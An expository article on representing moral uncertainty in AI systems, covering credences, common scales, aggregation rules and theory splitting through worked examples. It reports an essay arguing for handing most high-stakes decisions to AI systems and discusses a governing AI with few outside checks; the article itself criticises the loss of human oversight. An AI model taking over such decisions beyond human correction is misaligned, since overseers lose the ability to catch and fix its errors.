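# Moral uncertainty as a safeguard for powerful AI, and how its own settings can be wrong: credences, common scales and rules for combining moral theories

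## What it takes to make an AI morally uncertain

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could buy herself a pleasant restaurant meal, or four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all this but doesn't know whether she must give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Learning more about nets or malaria wouldn't settle that. A government can be in the same position over a carbon tax. Its members may know exactly how much the tax costs people alive today and how much it helps people later, but still be unsure how to weigh one group against the other.

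Suppose a doctor can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. One drug cures the first disease but kills anyone with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures either. The doctor has no moral doubts, since she knows she wants the patient well and is unsure only of the diagnosis. Most people would think it reckless of her to gamble on one of the complete cures, so her uncertainty about the diagnosis changes what she ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should count in a similar way. In another of their cases, Jane likes foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but finds the opposite view plausible too. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so it seems wrong of her to order the foie gras.

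Jane's case is easy because she gives up nothing by being careful. It supports the idea that moral doubt should sometimes affect a choice, but it doesn't show how to choose when each option is best on one theory and bad on another. The difficulties in designing an AI begin with choices of that kind.

### Why build the doubt into a machine

An AI's designers may give it the wrong values, either by writing down a goal that leaves out something important or by training it toward a moral view that later turns out to be mistaken. A powerful AI that is certain of that view will act on it fully, mistakes included. If the AI instead spreads its belief over several theories, the others can outweigh a mistake in one of them. *Moral Uncertainty*, a short section of an online AI safety textbook, argues for representing moral uncertainty in AI systems because an overconfident system could bring about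 outcomes that humans find morally reprehensible.

The designers are likely to be overconfident too. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and they see no reason to think ethics is an exception.

Kyle Bogosian made an early version of the proposal for machines in 2017. According to Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Bogosian began from the range of moral disagreement, argued that compromise between theories might be hard to reach, and adopted a voting procedure of MacAskill's in which the agent's confidence in each theory affects the result. They questioned the procedure because it seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being it, as with rival hypotheses in science, which many moral theorists would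 contest. They also suspected that such a mathematical method suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and are used to trade-offs, better than people who think some acts are absolutely forbidden.

A looser form of the idea has since reached a deployed system. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" and to avoid adopting a fixed ethical framework. Metaethical positions are views about what morality is, such as whether moral facts exist.

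### The sum and what goes into it

Bringing uncertainty into a calculation takes two quantities. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a given moral theory favours an option, written as a number where the theory allows it. Credence is the degree of belief given to a theory, from 0 to 1, and all the credences together sum to 1. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, put this in the form that current technical work uses: a theory *t* is a function that assigns a real number *t*(*a*) to each action *a*, and a second function *c* assigns each theory its credence. The expected choiceworthiness of an action is then

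EC(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*), summed over all theories *t*.

An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence in that theory, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. A gambler calculates expected winnings the same way, using payoffs and probabilities.

Besides credences, the sum requires a common scale, which is easier to overlook. Many theories' scores show only the relative size of gaps, for example that the step from option A to option B matters twice as much as the step from B to C. Multiplying all of such a theory's scores by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the theory unchanged, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. But multiplying one theory's scores by ten while leaving the others alone makes that theory count ten times as much in the decision. So somebody has to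 set an exchange rate, the number of units on one theory's scale that equal one unit on another's. A theory that only ranks options from best to worst has no meaningful gaps to convert.

Adding up the theories' values, weighted by credence, is a further choice that moral uncertainty does not require. An agent could instead follow the theory it finds most probable, or imagine a parliament whose delegates represent the theories in proportion to credence, as Newberry and Ord (2021) propose. MacAskill and colleagues defend adding only when the credences are well defined, each theory gives meaningful differences in value between options, and the theories can be compared with one another. Much of their book deals with cases where one of these conditions fails.

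A designer who leaves one of these settings out of the specification still sets it by default. If a programmer loads a single theory and never mentions credences, that theory has a credence of 1. Averaging five theories gives each a credence of 0.2. Adding up raw scores treats a point on one theory's scale as equal to a point on another's, which may be absurd if options happen to be scored out of ten under one theory and out of a thousand under another. A system with no stated rule for combining theories still combines them somehow, perhaps by the order in which the code checks them or by a pattern it learned in training.

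Published formalisms can also leave this gap. Szabo and Modgil say they do not consider how choiceworthiness values are assigned. That is a fair limit for a paper, but anyone who builds a system from their definitions will have to supply the missing scale. With Claude the gap is deliberate. Anthropic treats handling moral uncertainty as itself an ethical challenge and leaves it to the model's judgement, while acknowledging that its approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions. Its guidance on moral uncertainty contains no credences or exchange rates, so any trade-offs Claude makes must come from its training and its reading of the case.

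### A running example

The following example and its numbers are invented for this reference. A governing AI, one that sets policy for a whole society with few outside checks, must decide whether that society should expand into new territory rapidly, slowly or not at all. It has some credence in each of two moral theories. On the total-welfare theory, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives, so more settlements with more flourishing people are better. On the consent theory, a policy's moral value depends on whether the people it affects have agreed to it, and rapid expansion would far outpace any agreement.

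| Option | Total-welfare theory (credence 0.4) | Consent theory (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid expansion | 100 | 0 |
| Slow expansion | 70 | 7 |
| No expansion | 0 | 10 |

The theories rank the options in opposite orders, but both place slow expansion much nearer the top of their range than the bottom. The table gives the credences but no common scale for the two theories. The 100 in one column and the 10 in the other are on separate scales, so treating the first as ten times the second is already an assumption. The table also doesn't include a rule for choosing one policy from the six numbers.

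### Asking people does not avoid the choice

A designer may prefer to fill in such a table by surveying the public instead of having an engineer decide how much weight consent deserves. Szabo and Modgil treat credences in roughly this way, as a stand-in for the share of people who endorse each theory. On that reading, the 0.6 in the table would mean that six in ten people hold the consent theory, and it would no longer express anyone's doubt. This somewhat weakens the objection about a single correct theory, since a survey can count supporters whether or not there is a moral truth to find. But the number would no longer measure how likely the theory is to be true, since a popular view can still be very probably false.

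Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that a designer who turns to the public to avoid making moral commitments only moves those commitments elsewhere. Their argument depends on distinguishing several kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option into one assessment, from a single point of view. Uncertainty aggregation combines assessments across the situations the agent might be in and the moral views that might be right, each weighted by its probability. Social aggregation combines different people's judgements or preferences into a collective choice.

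Baum and Slavkovik's worked example shows how much a designer has to decide in value aggregation alone. A moderation system must either censor or leave up a post with the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. Censoring gets a plus for protecting children and a minus for suppressing a historical document. Leaving the post up gets a minus for exposing the child, a plus because the image is in the public domain and another plus for its historical importance. Counting only the pluses favors leaving it up by two to one. If the system instead judges each option by the factor it treats as most decisive, both options come out negative under the weighting Baum and Slavkovik try. A rule that requires at least two pluses permits leaving the post up, while a rule that lets any minus veto an option forbids both options. These rules give different results for the same photograph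 and the same factors, even before the designer has to combine the views of different people or moral theories.

Social aggregation also requires somebody to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to record and weigh what people say, and which procedure turns the answers into a decision. Kenneth Arrow's theorem in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, shows that no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, keep the comparison of two options independent of any third, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Choosing a procedure therefore means choosing which of these conditions to give up, which is as much a moral choice as a technical one.

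In the expansion case, the voters can't include the people who would be born in the new settlements, because no survey can reach them. Yet according to the total-welfare theory, they have a great deal at stake. And if the ballot records only first choices, it won't show that slow expansion does fairly well on both theories.

The argument shows that neither surveys nor training on human feedback are morally neutral, but it is weaker as a reason to stop asking people. Citizens who will never agree on a moral theory may still agree on a voting procedure, and a public procedure at least gives critics something specific to challenge. Baum and Slavkovik accept this, and ask designers to state their assumptions, let others scrutinise them and keep them open to revision.

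Their formula for uncertainty aggregation assumes that all moral views share a common scale, without explaining where that scale comes from, an omission that even careful authors can easily make. The formula extends expected choiceworthiness to factual doubt. For each pairing of a possible situation with a moral view, it multiplies the view's score for the option by the joint probability of the pair, then adds up the results. The common scale is part of the definition because every moral view outputs its scores in the same numerical domain.

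### Why the settings matter more when an AI governs

If Alice weighs her own pleasures badly against the needs of strangers, she misdirects £20. Her neighbours weigh them differently, so across a society many such errors partly cancel out. A governing AI applies one set of credences, one scale and one rule to everything it decides. If its scale gives consent too little weight in the decision about expansion, it does the same in housing, policing and medicine, so the errors don't cancel out.

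Something like this is already true of widely used models. Anthropic says that because so many people send Claude similar messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", and that its errors can repeat across conversations and be harder to correct than one person's mistake. This is one reason Anthropic wants Claude to keep to conventional behaviour for now, and to raise concerns or decline a task before taking any drastic step on its own.

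Even a setting that is reasonable on average can go wrong when an AI applies it everywhere. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It has time to save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on a forecast that the blockade will continue, and the robot gets that forecast wrong because its computing power is limited. They conclude that the robot should give less credence to utilitarianism when it assesses the insulin room, whatever share of the public supports the theory in general. One could reply that the robot's problem is factual, because a utilitarian calculation that accounted for its poor forecasting would already give less weight to the insulin. The practical worry remains even if that reply is right, because the AI would be applying credences that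 people gave in response to tidy hypothetical dilemmas to thousands of very different decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. If there are no moral facts, the essay proposes that the AI act as though it answered to a parliament of the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, totalists, who want the greatest sum of welfare, hold 50% of the seats. Another 30% go to a person-affecting view, on which (roughly) an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. The remaining 20% go to critical-level theories, on which an extra life is good only if its welfare passes a certain threshold.

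Those percentages serve as credences. They don't specify how the delegates vote or how much each may claim to have at stake, and according to the essay, such choices matter a great deal. The best world by critical-level standards might contain about 1% of the value that totalists think possible, while the totalists' best world might be actively bad by critical-level standards.

Bentham's Bulldog does want safeguards. The AI systems should prove themselves on smaller decisions first and stay willing to change their values in response to new evidence. Bogosian granted that a morally uncertain machine would make some errors but saw no alternative. When Boddington and colleagues read this, they thought of a more familiar remedy, keeping a human in the loop. Once people hand over most high-stakes decisions, that remedy is largely gone, and the AI would have to detect a bad exchange rate while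 using that same exchange rate to judge what counts as bad.

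## Choosing the moral theories and the credence each one gets

Szabo and Modgil read a credence as the share of people who endorse a theory, while MacAskill and colleagues read it as a degree of belief. Some authors use both readings. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) train simple software agents to act on several moral theories. They define a credence as the degree of belief that the agent or its designer has in a theory, and suggest setting it from the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. In their voting method, they treat the same number as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours the theory. A designer needs to know which reading applies before setting the number, because the two can give very different answers.

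### Probability of truth or share of support

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) asks how an AI should decide when the people it affects disagree about morality. The paper starts with two easier kinds of disagreement. If one friend thinks the cinema is open and another thinks it is closed, an AI planning their evening should treat their opinions as evidence about a fact and try to work out who is right. If one friend wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel, there is no fact to discover, and the AI should look for a plan both can accept.

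Moral disagreement could call for either an epistemic or a compromise solution, in Robinson's terms. An epistemic solution uses people's views as evidence about which moral claims are true. A compromise solution feeds those views into a procedure meant to be fair, such as a vote. Robinson also describes moral solutions, which apply a theory or an agreed principle such as human rights and largely ignore who believes what.

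Suppose a survey finds that 600 people in 1,000 hold the consent theory and 400 hold the total-welfare theory. The obvious weight for the consent theory in a compromise is 0.6. In an epistemic solution, the right credence depends on how good people are at finding moral truth. If both theories start at 0.5 and each person independently has a 51% chance of picking the true one, the 200-person margin raises the credence in the consent theory above 0.999. If people do no better than a coin toss, the credence stays at 0.5, and if they are right only 49% of the time, it falls below 0.001.

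The assumption of independence is unrealistic because people pick up their morals from the same schools, religions and relatives. A real survey is therefore much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate judgements. Robinson also doubts that the wisdom of crowds carries over to ethics. If finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a vote would produce a "folk morality" about as accurate as folk physics.

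Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest, because they either impose a contested theory or depend on agreement that often doesn't exist. Between the other two, Robinson proposes choosing whichever carries less moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how bad that would be. A vote based on healthcare preferences guessed from people's Amazon purchases may be riskier than an epistemic method that draws on the views of moral philosophers, but with better data the vote might be safer. That seems right, though the designer still has to make a moral judgement, because judging how bad a mistake would be requires some view of what is bad. People may also disagree about the method itself. An AI could be unsure whether to require seat belts but certain that a vote should settle it, while the people it serves reject the vote. Robinson concludes that the designer has to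 start somewhere, without full agreement or certainty.

### Where designers can get the numbers

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should be reasonably unsure of their moral views, but don't otherwise address which credences people should have. A designer who adopts their framework therefore has to get the credences from another source.

The easiest source of credences is the designers' own judgement. But designers are overconfident, and members of the same team may have similar educations and the same employer, so asking more of them adds little. Moral philosophers have spent longer on the arguments, but they are a self-selected group who studied much the same books. A survey of them is also likely to ask about broad families such as consequentialism. Nobody can score three expansion policies with a whole family of theories, so someone must still decide how to divide the family's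 credence among particular versions.

Members of the public have to live with the AI's decisions, which is a good reason to survey them. But few people hold a moral theory by name, so the credences depend heavily on how researchers translate their answers into theories. Another problem, as Szabo and Modgil point out, is that surveys typically use bare scenarios like the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to kill one person to save five. Respondents commonly object that they know nothing about the six people involved. Many have never faced anything like the dilemma and may have little confidence in their answers.

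Szabo and Modgil suggest that conversation could do better. They imagine an AI assistant helping a woman called Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. Sally leans towards Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously prioritised value for money in hotels, which favours Lanzarote, and she replies that she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant learns from her reply how much weight she gives each argument in this setting. The reasons behind her answer are much clearer than in a survey. But the assistant chose which arguments to raise, so it has influenced the credences it then records as hers.

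A language model can also supply the credences itself. *MET* (2026), a work on moral reasoning by language models in several languages, includes a prompt that gives the model a list of approaches to moral uncertainty. One is to "assign relative credibility to competing moral theories" and choose the most probable answer. The option contains no numbers, so a model that selects it must get the credences from its training, and no designer or member of the public has chosen them.

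### Inferring credences from choices

Researchers can infer people's moral theories from their choices instead of asking about the theories directly. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, did this with data from a 2017 experiment on Dutch transport policy. The 99 participants, all regular car commuters, supported or opposed each of 16 proposed schemes, which gave 1,584 choices. Every scheme raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

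Martinho and colleagues analysed the choices with a latent class model, which assumes that the population contains a few groups with different priorities but does not specify in advance who belongs to which. Fitting the model to the data estimates each group's size and how much weight its members give to each consequence. Martinho and colleagues treat each set of weights as a moral theory and each group's share of the population as the credence in that theory. They then score each policy by its expected choiceworthiness, using these shares in place of degrees of belief.

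They settled on three classes and named them. The weights in the table are negative because everyone dislikes increases in these four things.

| Class | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Want-it-all's | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |

In the first class, only the weight on tax is statistically significant.

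Martinho and colleagues chose the number of classes partly by judgment. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters; lower scores are better. The score fell from 1,479 with one class to 1,370 with three and 1,361 with four. They kept three because four or more would have been too many to interpret meaningfully and the fit improved less after the third. In a similar analysis of what people want from AI systems, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) followed the criterion and settled on four classes, though the researchers still had to name the classes themselves.

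Martinho and colleagues then imagined two AI systems choosing policies for a society. One used a single set of weights for everybody, and the other used the three classes. Both ranked the original 16 policies in the same order, but they disagreed on 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies (1.7%). In one of those cases, the single-class system chose faster travel with more deaths, while the three-class system chose the safer, slower policy. Martinho and colleagues take this as a sign that moral uncertainty matters, and think the morally uncertain system should generally prevail.

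The arithmetic suggests a more modest conclusion, that the 85 disagreements come from small differences between two sets of weights. Every class values a policy by a weighted sum of the same four consequences, so averaging the classes gives another weighted sum. The "morally uncertain" AI therefore chooses exactly as a morally certain AI with the averaged weights would. For example, the averaged weights count five deaths a year about 1.8 times as much as 20 minutes per working day, while the ratio is about 1.5 under the single-class weights in the supplement to *Computer Says I Don’t Know*.

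The shares are also doubtful as probabilities. Robinson lists the study among epistemic approaches, but on that reading its results would mean there is a 14% chance that vehicle tax matters morally and road deaths don't, which hardly anyone believes. The 14% makes more sense as a headcount, because taxpayers who want lower taxes deserve some say. Even then, the participants were choosing partly about their own money and time, and a person can want a tax cut without thinking it morally right. Everyone in the sample drove to work, so it left out people who only walk or cycle on the same roads.

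### Theories left off the list

The form of the model also excludes some moral views in advance. With a weighted sum, a large enough tax cut can always make up for an extra death, so the model can't represent someone who refuses on principle to trade lives for money. Martinho and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the linear form and suggest trying others, including models in which some trade-offs are taboo. Until someone uses such a model, the theory that forbids the trade has a credence of 0, although nobody decided that it was false.

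A credence of 0 is much worse than a low one if the AI is supposed to learn. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds on a theory by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose the designers of the governing AI give a credence of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, to a theory on which it is wrong to displace whatever already lives in the new territory. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false raises the odds to 10 to 99, a credence of about 0.09. A second piece of evidence that strong raises the credence to about 0.50, and a third to about 0.91. If the designers leave the theory out, its odds start at 0 and no such evidence can raise them.

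In Szabo and Modgil's definition, every credence lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no theory on the list can be ruled out completely, but a theory nobody thought of still gets no weight. Designers could give a tiny credence to every theory they can imagine, but that risks fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence controls the decision because the stakes are very high under that theory.

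The designers could also reserve some credence, say 0.1, for "none of the above". If someone later proposes a new theory, its credence can come out of the reserve. But the reserve doesn't affect today's decision, because an unknown theory has no scores for the three expansion policies. The AI can only leave it out of the sum, so the order of the policies stays the same. For the reserve to matter now, the designers would need a separate rule, such as favouring reversible policies when the reserve is large.

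All this assumes that people can recognise evidence for a moral theory. Robinson observes that people who disagree about a fact usually agree on what would prove it, but people who disagree about morality often don't. One philosopher might treat a strong public reaction against displacing wildlife as ten-to-one evidence for a theory, while another might dismiss it as sentimentality. So the designers need to decide what counts as evidence as well as each theory's starting credence.

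### One theory or two versions

Even a complete list of theories can be divided in different ways. My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory with the highest credence, chooses the policy of no expansion in the running example, because the consent theory has a credence of 0.6 against 0.4 and ranks that policy first. Suppose a philosopher points out that the consent theory has two versions. One requires the agreement of each person affected, and the other accepts the agreement of their elected representatives. Both give the three policies the same scores as before, and each gets a credence of 0.3. The total-welfare theory now has the highest credence, at 0.4, so the AI expands rapidly, even though nobody has changed their mind about expansion or about how likely it is that consent matters.

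MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of theory-individuation. They discuss a reply by Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who propose counting two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a situation where they would prescribe different things. This removes the arbitrariness, but it can let a theory with very little credence decide what to do. Suppose Tracy has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She isn't sure exactly how much more, so her 0.98 is divided equally among 98 versions that would disagree in a few rare cases. The test counts these as 98 separate theories with a credence of 0.01 each. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she must follow it even in a case where all 98 others oppose it.

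Some rules avoid the problem, such as choosing the option most likely to be permissible, which MacAskill and colleagues call My Favorite Option. This rule adds up credence by option, so the option of not expanding keeps its 0.6 however many versions of the consent theory there are, as long as they all still favour it.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is also immune if the versions keep the original scores, since 0.3 times a score plus 0.3 times the same score is 0.6 times that score. The versions' scores can differ as long as they average to the original, as when one version gives slow expansion 4, the other gives it 10, and the original score was 7. Rescaling each version separately can remove the immunity, because the rescaled scores may no longer average to the original ones.

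Under a voting rule, whether splitting a theory into versions changes the result can depend on how the rule uses credence. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods, a separate software agent votes on behalf of each theory and uses up a budget as it votes. If all the budgets are equal and the system multiplies the votes by credence afterwards, splitting a theory makes no difference as long as its versions have the same preferences. If credence sets the size of the budget instead, splitting can reverse the result. Ecoffet and Lehman find such a reversal when they divide deontology, which judges acts by whether they follow moral rules, into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each.

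This kind of reversal can happen when larger votes use up disproportionately more of a theory's budget. Suppose a vote of size *v* uses *v*². A utilitarian theory with a budget of 0.6 can cast a vote of 0.77, which beats the 0.63 that a single deontological theory can cast with 0.4. If the 0.4 is instead split equally between two deontological theories, each can cast a vote of 0.45, and they win with a total of 0.89.

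A rule that is immune to the splitting of theories doesn't help if the splitting happens before anyone sets the credences. If a designer lists four kinds of consequentialism and one kind of deontology and gives each an equal credence, consequentialism gets 0.8 in total, and any rule that uses credences will act on that 0.8. It is safer to divide credence among the broad families first and then among their versions, although designers will group the theories into families differently.

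### Credences that change with the action

So far each theory has had one credence for the whole decision. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should depend on the context and should differ even between actions within a single decision. Their main example is the firefighting robot, which must choose between the insulin and the patient and can't forecast the blockade reliably. They also name other circumstances that should lower a theory's credence. Rules do badly in situations their authors didn't foresee, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance. An act that people demanded in a survey may stop being a duty when an alternative with fewer drawbacks turns up.

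To adjust the credences, Szabo and Modgil rate how well each theory can judge each action in the circumstances, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. They multiply each credence by the rating and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. The robot starts with 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the insulin room, utilitarianism gets 0.1 because it depends on the shaky forecast, and deontology gets 1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient's room, both theories get 1, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version takes the smaller of the rating and the credence instead of multiplying them, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the insulin room after rescaling.

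With the cautious version and Szabo and Modgil's illustrative scores, the insulin room has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.2 and the patient's room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also do so with the unadjusted credences, which give 0.6 and 1.2, so this example doesn't show that the adjustment is needed.

In their next example, the adjustment does change the choice, with a strange result. Two-level utilitarianism, which uses moral rules where it has them and calculations of consequences elsewhere, replaces deontology. Its rule about saving lives covers the patient, but its judgement about the insulin depends on the same poor forecast as that of ordinary act utilitarianism, which uses calculations in every case. The robot's computing power is now so limited that every such calculation gets a rating of 0.1, and only the rule-based judgement gets 1.

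| Theory | Insulin room: adjusted credence | Insulin room: score | Patient's room: adjusted credence | Patient's room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |

The insulin room totals 2.2 and the patient's room about 2.61, so the robot saves the patient, even though both theories rank saving the insulin higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put one action above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with any adjustment that can produce every possible set of credences, if suitable credences can change the combined result enough under the rule for combining theories. Expected choiceworthiness and both of their adjustments meet these conditions.

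They see this as a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where they say every department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments and the adjusted credences to the application numbers.

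The comparison explains the arithmetic well, but it doesn't justify the robot's choice. At Berkeley, someone who wants to know whether admissions staff treated women unfairly should look at the figures for each department, because the overall figure also reflects which departments people applied to. If the robot's case is parallel, it should trust the verdict the theories share, which is to save the insulin.

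It is also unclear what the adjusted numbers measure. The number for act utilitarianism is 0.6 for one room and 0.13 for the other, so it can't be the probability that the theory is true or the share of people who hold it, since neither depends on the room. The ratings seem to describe how far the robot should trust a particular score. The method is odd even as a measure of trust, because rescaling removes the distrust whenever it applies equally to all the theories. Both theories' scores for the insulin room are rated only 0.1, yet after rescaling they count as much as if they were fully reliable.

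A simpler fix is to put the doubt about the forecast into the scores. Suppose that allowing for an early end to the blockade halves both scores for the insulin room, from 1 to 0.5 and from 4 to 2. With the original credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the insulin room totals 1.1 and the patient's room 1.2. The robot still saves the patient, but two-level utilitarianism now agrees with it, so the robot no longer overrides a unanimous verdict. Szabo and Modgil could reply that a small robot in a fire has no time to work out how wrong its forecasts might be, and that adjusting credences is a quick substitute. They leave to further work whether agents ought to use either of their adjustments.

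Letting credences vary with the context is much less troubling than letting them vary with the action. A robot could use one set of credences in fires and another in ordinary wards without violating the Pareto principle, as long as it used the same set for every action it was comparing. Using one set per decision also helps anyone auditing a governing AI. If an auditor finds that every theory ranks slow expansion above some rival policy, they know the rival can't have higher expected choiceworthiness, whatever the credences and exchange rates are. The auditor can't rely on that check if the credences change with the action.

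## Comparing the stakes of different moral theories

The theories in the running example disagree about expansion, so the AI's choice depends on the exchange rate between their scales.

The usual method for scoring options under a theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts with how the theory ranks gambles. If rapid expansion scores 100 and no expansion scores 0, slow expansion scores 70 on the total-welfare theory when that theory ranks it equal to a gamble with a 70% chance of rapid expansion and a 30% chance of none. Multiplying 100, 70 and 0 by 10 and adding 5 gives 1,005, 705 and 5, which fit that ranking equally well. This is a positive affine transformation, which replaces each score *u* with *ku* + *c*, where *k* is greater than 0. The ranking of gambles fixes a theory's scores only up to such a transformation, so it determines neither the zero nor the unit.

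The free zero doesn't affect the ranking, because adding 5 to all of one theory's scores raises every policy's total by the same amount. The free unit can change which policy wins, even when the theories and credences stay the same. If a consent point counts the same as a total-welfare point, rapid expansion wins, with credence-weighted totals of 40 for rapid expansion, 32.2 for slow expansion and 6 for none. If a consent point counts for 10 total-welfare points, slow expansion wins, with totals of 40, 70 and 60. If it counts for 100, no expansion wins, with totals of 40, 448 and 600. Without an exchange rate, adding the scores makes no more sense than averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius, a comparison from *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*.

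Designers could set the rate by a statistical rule, such as giving every theory the same range. Many philosophers instead look for it in what each theory counts as valuable and why.

### Whether there is anything to compare

Sceptics think there is no correct exchange rate between moral theories. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, quotes a case from J. L. Hudson in which an agent has a credence of 0.6 that pleasure is the only good and 0.4 that self-realization is. One act produces ten units of pleasure and two of self-realization, while another produces nine and thirty. Hudson thinks the agent can't say whether the gain of 28 units of self-realization is bigger than the loss of one unit of pleasure, because she is certain that one of the two goods is worthless and therefore that they share no measure.

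A more general argument is that if a moral theory only ranks options and gambles, its unit of value is arbitrary, so it is meaningless to call a unit on one theory larger or smaller than a unit on another.

Some sceptics add that even natural comparisons have absurd results. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If each person starts with one unit of happiness, the total rises by 6 billion units and the average falls by half a unit. Suppose a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness. An agent unsure which of the two matters should then choose the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is what matters.

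MacAskill and colleagues reply that the general argument would rule out some comparisons that seem obvious. Two forms of utilitarianism could agree completely about humans while only one of them counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is then worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the other. It would be strange to insist that human lives must have lost value because animals turned out to matter too. Someone who thinks eating chicken is probably fine should still worry that it might be a grave wrong, and her worry depends on how bad the wrong would be, which a rank doesn't convey. That worry would be hard to explain if, as a sceptic could say, people who make such comparisons are only noticing how high an option ranks on each theory.

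One reply to Hedden's result is that a theory with more at stake ought to count for more. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had ruled this risk out, it would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead, but that was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad than it seemed.

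The reply is convincing against the sceptic but offers little reassurance to someone designing an AI. Suppose an AI divides its credence between total utilitarianism and a version that counts only people who already exist, and gives existing people the same value under both. MacAskill and colleagues put the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more, compared with about 7 billion people alive when they wrote. Total utilitarianism would then determine the AI's choices on almost every question about the long-term future, even if the AI gave it very little credence.

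### Using what the theories share

Not every kind of agreement between theories can give them a common unit. Andrew Sepielli once suggested finding options whose differences in value stand in the same ratio on both theories, and treating those differences as equal in size. MacAskill and colleagues test this on utilitarianism and a form of prioritarianism that values a life by the square root of its length. On both theories, saving a second 16-year-old matters as much as saving the first, so the ratios match. If each would live nine more years, the gain from saving one is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. With 64-year-olds, the utilitarian gain is still 9 but the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian point equals about 17 utilitarian points, which contradicts the first result. Sepielli later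 gave up the proposal.

Tarsney compares theories through the values they share instead of by matching patterns. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure matters but unsure whether beauty does. She has a credence of *p* in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − *p* in a theory that values both. Both theories treat pleasure the same way, so she can use a unit of it as her common measure. She can define a unit of beauty as the amount worth one unit of pleasure on the theory that values both. The expected value of an option is its units of pleasure plus (1 − *p*) times its units of beauty.

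A theory that values two goods can also connect theories that value only one each. In Hudson's case, suppose the agent has a little credence in a theory on which a unit of pleasure and a unit of self-realization are worth the same. The expected value is then roughly 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for pleasure and 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 for self-realization, which is much higher. This answers Hudson for any agent who isn't quite certain that one of the goods is worthless. But the answer is rather fragile, because a theory in which the agent has almost no credence sets the exchange rate between the two main theories.

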